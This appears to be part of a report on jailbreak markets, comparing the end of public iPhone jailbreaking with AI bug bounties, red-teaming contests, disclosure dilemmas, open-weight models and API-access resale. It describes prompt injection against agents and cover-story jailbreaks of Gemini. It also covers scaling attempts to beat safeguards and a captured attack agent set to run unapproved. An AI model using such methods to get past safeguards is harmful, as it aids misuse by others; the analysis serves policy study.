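The exemption covers people who jailbreak a phone but not those who distribute the tools, because the Librarian has no power to lift the law's separate ban on distribution. Even so, the exemption made the hobby more respectable, and jailbreakers could use their real names with less worry. Game consoles had no such exemption. In January 2011 Sony sued George Hotz, who had become known for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, after he published a way to jailbreak the PlayStation 3, and they settled that April.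 A few months later, Apple gave Allegra an internship.

### Million-dollar exploits

Code that jailbreaks a phone from a web page can also let a spy take over the phone. Hobbyists had been giving such code away, but governments were willing to pay a great deal for it. In August 2016, researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates surveillance, found that someone had sent a link to Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. Opening the link would have secretly jailbroken his iPhone and installed spyware.

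In September 2015, Zerodium, a company that bought and resold exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. It told Fortune (2015) that its customers were government organizations and large corporations. It was spending $400,000 to $600,000 a month on other exploits, so the prize equaled about two months of those purchases. Apple didn't announce a bounty until August 2016, and at first it was open only to a few invited researchers.

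| Date | Buyer | Highest advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million |
| August 2016 | Apple | $200,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million |
| December 2019 | Apple, now open to everyone | $1 million, before bonuses |
| October 2025 | Apple | $2 million, before bonuses |

These prices are for the rarest exploits, so they don't show what a typical finder earned. The two buyers also didn't ask for exactly the same things.

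Some finders had a reason to keep their discoveries secret even without a buyer. Vice reports that Luca Todesco jailbroke the iPhone 7 within hours of receiving it in September 2016, because he had saved most of the flaws he needed from earlier versions. Publishing them would have alerted Apple to them. Gospel Herald's *No iOS 10.3.2/11 Jailbreak Release* quotes him as saying that he couldn't continue his research if he killed his "own bugs".

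### Why public iPhone jailbreaks became rare

By 2017, according to Vice, many former jailbreakers had joined security firms or Apple itself. The Next Web's *iPhone jailbreaking is pretty much over* (2017) reports that two of the main sources of software for jailbroken phones closed that November. Apple had also copied the most popular features. Freeman described the result as a kind of death spiral in which fewer people jailbroke their phones, so fewer developers wrote anything interesting for them, which gave people even less reason to jailbreak.

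iDownloadBlog's *jailbreaking iPhones is officially a thing of the past* blames Apple's stronger security and its bounties, which it says soaked up the community's useful flaws. The dates suggest that the bounties played a smaller part, at least at first. Public jailbreaking was already in decline in 2017, when Apple's program was by invitation only and its top reward was less than a seventh of Zerodium's. Private buyers, jobs, better security and a more useful phone had all reduced the supply or the demand by then. A bigger bounty, open to everyone from late 2019, may have kept the hobby from recovering.

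People never lost the skill to jailbreak iPhones. In June 2026, security researchers published an exploit for a flaw in the iPhone's hardware that Apple can't fix with a software update (TechSpot, *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years*). In August, 326 days after Apple released iOS 26, Lars Fröder released the first public jailbreak for it. On iOS 26, the jailbreak worked only on devices with A12 and A13 chips, which date from 2018 and 2019 (TechSpot, *A jailbreak for iOS 26 is finally here, 326 days after launch*). In October, the security company Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of the new iPhone 18 Pro at a conference in Paris. It was the first jailbreak since iOS 9, a version from 2015, to survive a restart without help from a computer (WinFuture, *iOS 27-Hack*, 2026).

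Professionals can therefore still break into the newest iPhone, while owners who want a free tool wait almost a year and need an old phone. This benefits Apple's customers only to the extent that the professionals report what they find.

### What AI providers pay for

Anthropic and OpenAI have paid mainly for universal jailbreaks, and mainly where the answers could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

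| Date | Program | Top reward | What the finder had to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | $15,000 | A new universal jailbreak of safeguards not yet released |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | $25,000 | A universal jailbreak of updated classifiers |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | $25,000 | One prompt that gets answers to ten biology and chemistry questions |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | $25,000 | One prompt that gets answers to five biology questions |
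| July 2026 | OpenAI | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak for biology |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | None | A jailbreak of Fable 5 for cyberattacks |

Anthropic gave participants early access to its new safeguards, and in the next round let them attack its classifiers on a version of Claude. OpenAI (2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reserved the full reward for the first person to succeed, so someone who found an equally good jailbreak a day later might get nothing. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward and made this temporary program a permanent private one (OpenAI, 2026).

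Applicants give OpenAI their name, affiliation and experience. Those it accepts must sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). Under the 2025 and April 2026 terms, the NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. These conditions are demanding for someone who has built a reputation under a pseudonym.

Few participants earn anything. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total to the four people who passed every level of its public test in February 2025, and the other 335 participants got nothing. The total comes to about $15 for each hour spent by all participants combined.

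*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical security flaw in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. A universal jailbreak for biology therefore pays more than most critical flaws but less than exceptional ones.

The bigger gap concerns jailbreaks in other subjects. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026 but excluded jailbreaks. The program does cover prompt injection attacks that work at least half the time. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack another person's AI agent. The choice makes commercial sense because a hijacked agent harms OpenAI's own customer, whereas a customer who uses a jailbreak gets what he wants, and any harm falls mostly on other people.

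Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offer even less. Their programs for reporting vulnerabilities explicitly exclude jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Google says this is because jailbreaks take long, cross-disciplinary work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

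Both have a professional interest in better reporting channels, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers. But companies' published rules support much of their complaint.

Anthropic's newest program, which began after the government's June 2026 directive against Fable 5, lets anyone report cyber jailbreaks of the model without signing an NDA. Finders can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected companies. They can get public credit but no money, whereas they can earn $50,000 from OpenAI if they keep quiet.

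### Contests and the shrinking pool of amateurs

A contest offers prize money and lets many people compete openly. In HackAPrompt, held in 2023, more than 2,800 people sent over 600,000 prompts to three models. They had to trick the models into producing a set phrase, so a winning prompt didn't reveal anything dangerous, and the organizers could publish all the prompts for researchers.

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, opened its Arena in September 2024, where contestants compete for prizes by getting models to break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first competition, contestants often jailbroke open models from Chinese labs within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. The best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne.

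In a larger competition in the spring of 2025, contestants made 1.8 million attempts to hijack 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. Those odds would not deter an attacker who can easily try again.

By October 2026, when Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a $300,000 prompt injection contest, the work had become much more technical. Contestants now have to set up a test environment and plant hidden text where an agent will find it. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people were both able and willing to do this. The Arena's Discord community had about 15,000 members, but he thought it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep them interested.

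The relaunched Arena has beginners' challenges, training certificates and a way for the best contestants to get paid testing work, so the company is training new people as the supply of self-taught ones shrinks. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. Two of the four were funding attacks on AI agents while excluding jailbreaks from their own reporting programs.

### Promises not to sue

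A legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to take action against people who look for weaknesses in good faith and follow its rules. It matters because testing a safeguard usually breaks the provider's terms. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also isn't clear that getting a chatbot to break its rules counts as security research.

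The rules for Anthropic's ordinary security bounty, dated May 7, 2026, show how narrow a safe harbor can be. The company promises not to sue researchers who follow the rules, but it alone decides who has acted in good faith. Researchers must not demand payment as a condition of reporting a flaw, and they must wait for written confirmation before telling anyone else about it. The program does not cover jailbreaks. People who find jailbreaks can email them to a separate address, but the policy does not make clear whether the promise not to sue also protects these people.

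An exemption like the one for iPhones probably wouldn't solve this. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to create one for research on generative AI, after the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' problems came mostly from providers' terms and account bans, which copyright law doesn't control. iPhone jailbreakers worked on phones they owned, but people who jailbreak a closed model work on the provider's computers, and the provider can lock them out without going to court.

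### Publish, report, sell or keep

Someone who has found a working bypass has four choices.

| Choice | What the finder may gain | What the finder may lose | What happens to the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish it | Recognition | The account, and any chance of payment | Anyone can use it until the provider fixes it |
| Report it | A reward, or credit | Often the right to talk about it | The provider can fix it |
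| Sell it | Money | Reputation, and possibly liberty | The buyer uses it in secret |
| Keep it | Continued use | Recognition, if somebody else publishes first | It stays open |

To someone who already has a bypass, a bounty is worth roughly the reward times the chance of getting it. If he thinks his report has a one in five chance of being accepted by OpenAI, the $50,000 reward is worth $10,000 to him on average. The company that pays the reward also judges the report, by a standard he can't see. A clearer standard or a right of appeal could attract as many finders as a larger reward.

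A bounty is less attractive to someone who hasn't found a bypass yet. Testers spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, and even a guaranteed $50,000 would have paid them only about $29 an hour. As safeguards improve, bounties at this level will attract people who enjoy the search or already have a bypass, but can't support many full-time specialists.

Providers probably don't need to match the prices paid for iPhone exploits to outbid criminals. The jailbroken chatbot service Kriminal.ai would have earned less than $2,000 in message fees from all the traffic it claimed. But OpenAI offers its largest jailbreak reward for biology, while advertisements on crime forums mostly promise help with hacking. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in GPT-5.6, often within hours, before the model went on public sale in July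 2026. An outsider who found one after the release would have had no standing reward to claim from OpenAI, so a criminal could have outbid it with any payment.

Confidentiality matters most to people who work for recognition. Many jailbreakers do the work mainly for an audience, and an NDA takes that audience away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a participant in an online discussion of OpenAI's program who was interested in the work but thought the NDA was "a lot to ask". Finders who refuse such terms often publish on X instead, where criminals can read the jailbreak as soon as the provider can.

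Pliny the Liberator has publicly made two of the four choices. In August 2025 OpenAI announced a $500,000 challenge to find new risks in its open-weight gpt-oss models. Dataconomy reports that he published his jailbreaks of the models instead of submitting them privately. In July 2026 he kept a technique to himself.

The June directive against Fable 5 had given anyone who wants powerful models to remain available a new reason not to publish serious jailbreaks, since doing so might lead to another shutdown or stricter laws. Keeping a technique secret would also keep it working. But outsiders can't test an unpublished technique to judge how good it is. Even though Pliny had posted examples, Anthropic had disputed his claims about Fable 5 in June.

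Fear of lawsuits can also make companies reluctant to hear about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's record of a known danger might later help people sue it for negligence. The June directive had the opposite effect on Anthropic, which then needed to show that it handled such reports well. A rule that penalized companies for ignoring a report, but not for receiving one, would remove the incentive to avoid hearing about jailbreaks.

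Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks gives a technique zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the full score if it is public. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but it means that finders who want a high rating can get one by publishing. Providers would do better to base rewards and credit on what a jailbreak can do, regardless of how many people know about it.

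### Whether paying finders makes things worse

Bounties and contests may train attackers. Gray Swan openly teaches beginners, and someone who learns to hijack an agent in a contest could do it elsewhere. To reduce the danger, the company uses simulated environments and public models with safeguards, and limits less protected models to vetted people who have signed NDAs. It also bars contestants from future contests if they ignore an agent that misbehaves. None of this controls what people do with their skills later, and no one seems to have measured how many misuse them. But most people who learned to jailbreak in 2023 learned from public forums, so the training was available without contests.

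The complaint about secrecy is stronger. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's bounty for chemical and biological jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose even resolved ones without permission. A jailbreak that also works on other companies' models may therefore be reported only to Anthropic. Researchers can't study what has been found, and the finder can't use it to get a job. In software security, the finder usually keeps a flaw secret for a few months while the company fixes it, then publishes. For a weapons-related jailbreak, the exact prompt and the model's answers might have to stay secret for much longer, but the finder could still describe the weakness in general terms and take credit for it.

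Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and pay finders from a shared fund. CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled software flaws in much the same way since 1988, but without paying finders. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into the same system, though it will help only if the companies respond.

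Bounties do little to stop people who resell access. OpenAI's safety program pays for reports of ways to evade account bans or fool its checks on whether a customer is trustworthy, and resellers rely on weaknesses like these. A hobbyist who finds one might report it, but a reseller who depends on it for income would be giving up his business for a single payment. Someone with a stolen key has no new weakness to report.

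## What the record predicts, and where the comparison breaks

Phone phreaks had only AT&T's long-distance network to break into. If Anthropic or OpenAI refuses a request, the user can try another company's model, or download an open-weight one and run it with no provider watching. This is one of five differences that change what the older communities can teach about AI.

### Open-weight models as an outside option

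AT&T's new signaling made blue boxes useless because phreaks had almost no other network to play their tones on. If Anthropic made its own models impossible to jailbreak, people could still jailbreak other companies' models. A complete fix by one company would therefore achieve much less than AT&T's did in the 1970s. That makes evidence of displacement more relevant, such as pirates moving to other sites when British courts blocked only The Pirate Bay.

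*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, measured how good open-weight models, the alternative to jailbroken closed ones, are at hacking. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. A long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open model. Safeguards did little to hinder the testers.

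Open models can trail closed ones by only a few months and still be much less capable. In April 2026 two closed models made some of the biggest jumps AISI had ever measured, and the institute doesn't know whether open models will repeat them. Anyone who needs the best model for hacking still has to get past a provider's safeguards.

Attackers already use both routes. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that attacks by AI agents had risen markedly since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) concerns software that security testers wrote to automate break-ins and that attackers have adopted. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to this software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers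 reportedly used one such tool, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October.

Martin's account gives no figures for either route, so it is hard to say which matters more. But if attackers can use either, closing one will send some of them to the other. The NCSC also found nothing new in the attacks, which exploited familiar weaknesses. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The tools are also easy to detect, at least for now.

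### A provider that receives every request

The provider of a closed model receives every jailbreak used on it, even one that its author has shared with only three friends. AT&T, by contrast, had to scan calls in secret to learn how many people were using blue boxes, and the warez scene could hide its work from publishers until a release leaked.

This makes arrests less necessary than they were for AT&T, and fixes more effective. Google describes an attacker who used a cover story to get its Gemini model to help with phishing and break-ins. Google disabled what the attacker was using, then used what it had learned to improve both its filters and the model. This didn't require a court case, and it also protected against other people who had the same idea. But the attacker had used the story for several weeks, so a provider may receive a request long before it recognizes the request's purpose.

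A provider also can't monitor people who stop using its models. *Anthropic’s first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that Anthropic sees misuse of only its own models, and that more skilled attackers may deliberately choose others. Anthropic's figures therefore probably understate what the best attackers do.

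### Programs that search for bypasses

Phreaks and pirates depended on a few gifted people to find the bypasses that everyone else used, so hiring or arresting one of them could make a big difference. It will make less difference if software can find the bypasses. Pliny said he had used several AI agents together in his claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used both automated search and human testers to get past most of 12 published defenses.

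A program can make up for a low success rate by trying more often. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, about one attempt in 30 hijacked an AI agent. If attempts were independent, 30 at that rate would give a 64 percent chance of at least one success, and 100 would give 97 percent. If better safeguards cut the rate to one in 100,000, an attacker would need about 69,000 attempts for an even chance, which is too many for a person to type but not for a program to send. Real attempts aren't independent, because a trick that has failed once will probably fail again, so these figures overstate the attacker's chances.

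Making 69,000 attempts also costs money, and a provider is likely to notice if they all come from one account. Stolen access helps with both problems. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent whose instructions the security company Symantec captured by posing as an unprotected AI service. The agent had instructions to work for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, on models whose owners would unknowingly pay for the computing. It was looking for vulnerable servers, but people searching for jailbreaks could get computing the same way.

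Providers can automate the search for jailbreaks too, and they can run it on their own models before release without risking account bans. So it isn't clear which side automation will help more, but it makes the older lessons about individual talent less reliable.

### When one success is enough

A record company is better off if an anti-piracy law raises its sales, even though most of the piracy continues. Police can reasonably count a takedown as progress if it cuts denial-of-service attacks for a few weeks. Both measures reduce the total number of offenses, but for some uses of AI the total isn't what matters most.

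The formula for repeated attempts also works for a group of people. Suppose that ten people want to build a biological weapon, that each has a 10 percent chance of getting the necessary help from a model, and that one success would be a catastrophe. The chance of at least one success is 65 percent. If an intervention stops five of the ten, the chance falls to 41 percent, so halving the number of dangerous people reduces the risk by only a little more than a third.

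Results from piracy and booters therefore apply fairly well to stolen accounts and routine hacking, where the harm adds up case by case. They are a poor guide to biological weapons, and may become a poor guide to hacking too. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on December 1 the NCSC told organizations to reassess their risks, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so the result gives an idea of what a complete jailbreak could unlock.

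### Goods that buyers can't inspect

People who buy access to a model often can't tell which model is answering, and nearly half of the endpoints in the CISPA audit failed an identity check. Older swindles, such as the sham phone company that sold unlimited calls, are therefore a better guide to this market than cases where the goods worked.

Customers may even be wrong about who can see their requests. According to Google, the criminal AI service Xanthorox was presented as an independent model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Its customers presumably thought no commercial provider could see their requests, but a provider that recognized the traffic could have cut them all off. Ten advertised criminal AI services may therefore run on the same one or two commercial models.

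### Who left the records

The history is also lopsided. Much of the evidence about phreaks comes from people who enjoyed talking to journalists, and memoirs make the hobby look more playful than it often was. Businessmen were the largest group of blue box users the phone company questioned, but hardly anyone has recorded their stories.

Court files distort things differently, because prosecutors have reason to make defendants look organized and losses look large. In the Neidorf case, for example, the phone company valued its document at far more than it was worth. Famous release groups also make the warez scene look more stable than it was, since most groups were active only briefly.

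Studies that count attacks, sales or releases avoid much of this bias, so they deserve more weight than the anecdotes, even though they tend to cover booters and film piracy rather than phreaking. No comparable studies of jailbreaks exist yet. Current accounts depend heavily on security companies and criminals' boasts, and Sophos' *AI in the underground* warns that nobody has validated many of the criminals' claims about AI.

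### Six forecasts to the end of 2029

The percentages below are judgments of how likely each forecast is to come true in the next three years.

| Forecast | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Public performers, closed groups and paid services grow apart | 65% | Most jailbreaks inside paid services still come from public posts |
| Access resale outgrows the trade in techniques | 85% | Spending on jailbreaks and jailbroken chatbots grows faster than spending on access |
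| Fraud against buyers becomes a main limit on the market | 50% | Resale keeps growing quickly while audits still find about half of endpoints failing |
| Prosecutions concentrate on resale and theft | 90% | More people face charges for writing or sharing jailbreaks than for stealing or selling access |
| Strong safeguards on closed models push hobbyists to open-weight models | 65% | Closed models get harder to jailbreak, but open models' share of hobbyists' posts doesn't rise |
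| Working jailbreaks for the strongest models become scarcer in public and dearer in private | 60% | Confirmed universal jailbreaks still appear in public within days of most launches, or providers' top rewards stay at $50,000 or less |

### Performers, closed groups and sellers

Performers need to publish their jailbreaks, while sellers and closed groups need to keep theirs secret. When jailbreaks are plentiful, one person can publish some and keep others secret, but when they are scarce, that person has to choose, as iPhone jailbreakers did in the 2010s.

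Pliny's decision in July 2026 to withhold a technique fits this pattern. The growth of paid services fits it too. Google found that the underground market for illicit AI tools matured in 2025.

Other evidence shows that the groups are still closely connected. The crime-forum seller Trim published a free guide before offering a service, and most of the jailbreaks that Sophos found on such forums were already public elsewhere. Closed groups are hard to observe, so the split could happen without anyone being able to confirm it.

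### Access and techniques

AT&T's new signaling gradually made blue boxes useless, but the trade in stolen calling codes continued. Access resellers can likewise replace the accounts they lose, and they have far more potential customers than jailbreak sellers do.

Criminal demand for accounts with Gemini, Claude and several coding tools has risen sharply, and their average price more than doubled in 2026, according to Google research reported by SecurityBrief US. The trade has also become more specialized. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists separate businesses that collect accounts, supply phone numbers and create fake credentials, and Lenhard found price-comparison sites and affiliate programs for resellers.

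IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) gives a second-hand figure of tens of thousands of resellers in China. Some have responded to tighter controls by signing business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon through shell companies they set up in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States. Witnesses described the same kind of displacement to the FCC in the 1990s.

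The forecast could fail if Chinese customers stop wanting American models. IANS reports that scholars and engineers in China still prefer Claude for writing code, but a good enough open model at half the price might change their minds.

### Fraud against buyers

Honest sellers struggle when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose a month of real access is worth $10 to a customer and an imitation is worth $2. If 60 percent of sellers cheat, a sensible customer will pay at most $5.20 (0.4 × $10 + 0.6 × $2). An honest seller with costs of $6 must quit or start cheating, which makes customers even warier. The economist George Akerlof described this spiral in 1970, with used cars as his example.

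The 60 percent figure comes from *倒卖Token,隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The article cites a website that tests resellers and found signs of adulterated Claude access at about 60 percent of them. The true share is probably lower, since customers are most likely to test sellers they already suspect. Cheating is clearly profitable, though. Sellers who buy through regular channels now keep only about 30 percent of what they charge, and some have closed within a week of opening, while one suspiciously cheap seller seemed to be keeping more than 70 percent. Many customers also pay in advance, and when OpenAI closes a lot of accounts, some small sellers vanish with the money.

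Despite all this, the market has kept growing. Customers can consult the testing sites or choose a seller with a reputation to protect. On May 1, 2026, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched a relay service, and six days later he said it had over 1.7 million registered users. Fraud may push customers to larger sellers rather than out of the market, so the forecast gets only even odds.

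### Who will face charges

Prosecutors will probably pursue the theft of API keys first, because stealing a key is a crime and publishing a jailbreak is generally lawful. AT&T also started with easier cases, those against bookmakers.

Sellers in China may have little to fear from American courts, but Chinese police can detain them. In May 2026 Shanghai police detained the operator of a transfer station who had resold foreign models through accounts collected in bulk, and released the operator on bail after 37 days, 华尔街见闻 reports. The article compares the business to selling unlicensed VPNs, so the offense would be bypassing China's internet controls, regardless of Anthropic's terms. Feldman and two co-authors want the US government to pursue resellers too.

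The forecast covers people who supply jailbreaks or access, not those who commit other crimes with a model's answers. It would be most likely to fail if a disaster led legislators to ban distributing jailbreaks, as California once banned plans for blue boxes.

### Hobbyists and open models

Someone who wants explicit fiction has little reason to try to get past a strong filter when an uncensored open model will write it at once. He doesn't need a powerful computer, because he can pay a company to run the model for him. Unlike the pirates who moved to another site when one was blocked, he usually isn't breaking any law.

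Criminals have been slower to switch to open models. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models took more expertise and computing power. Lawfare describes a lone hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, though it also reports that open models speed up the work of experts. But unlike these hackers, a hobbyist who wants a story doesn't need a very capable model.

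The forecast fits the role-players of 2023 much better than it fits Pliny's followers, who want a safeguard to beat. Better adult modes could also keep some of the role-players on closed services.

### Scarcer in public, dearer in private

When jailbreaks are hard to find, the people who discover them have more reason to keep them private, and buyers have fewer sellers. The iPhone is the clearest precedent, since Apple's bug bounties rose as free public jailbreaks became rare.

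AISI's tests suggest that universal jailbreaks for biological misuse have become much harder to find. Data on private jailbreak prices is scarce, so the rewards that providers offer are the best substitute. OpenAI doubled its top reward for a biology jailbreak to $50,000 in July 2026, but that is only one change by one company. The higher prices for stolen accounts reflect the value of access and are weak evidence of what a technique is worth.

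AISI also found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in GPT-5.6, often within hours, so jailbreaks may be scarce only for the subjects that providers guard most heavily. The attackers Symantec caught had put a jailbreak in their agent's instructions, which suggests they expected it to work on commercial models, but we can't tell from a decoy whether it would have.

Automated search for jailbreaks is the biggest threat to this forecast. If a program running on stolen accounts can find a new jailbreak overnight, attackers will have little reason to pay much for one, and hobbyists will again lose little money by giving theirs away.
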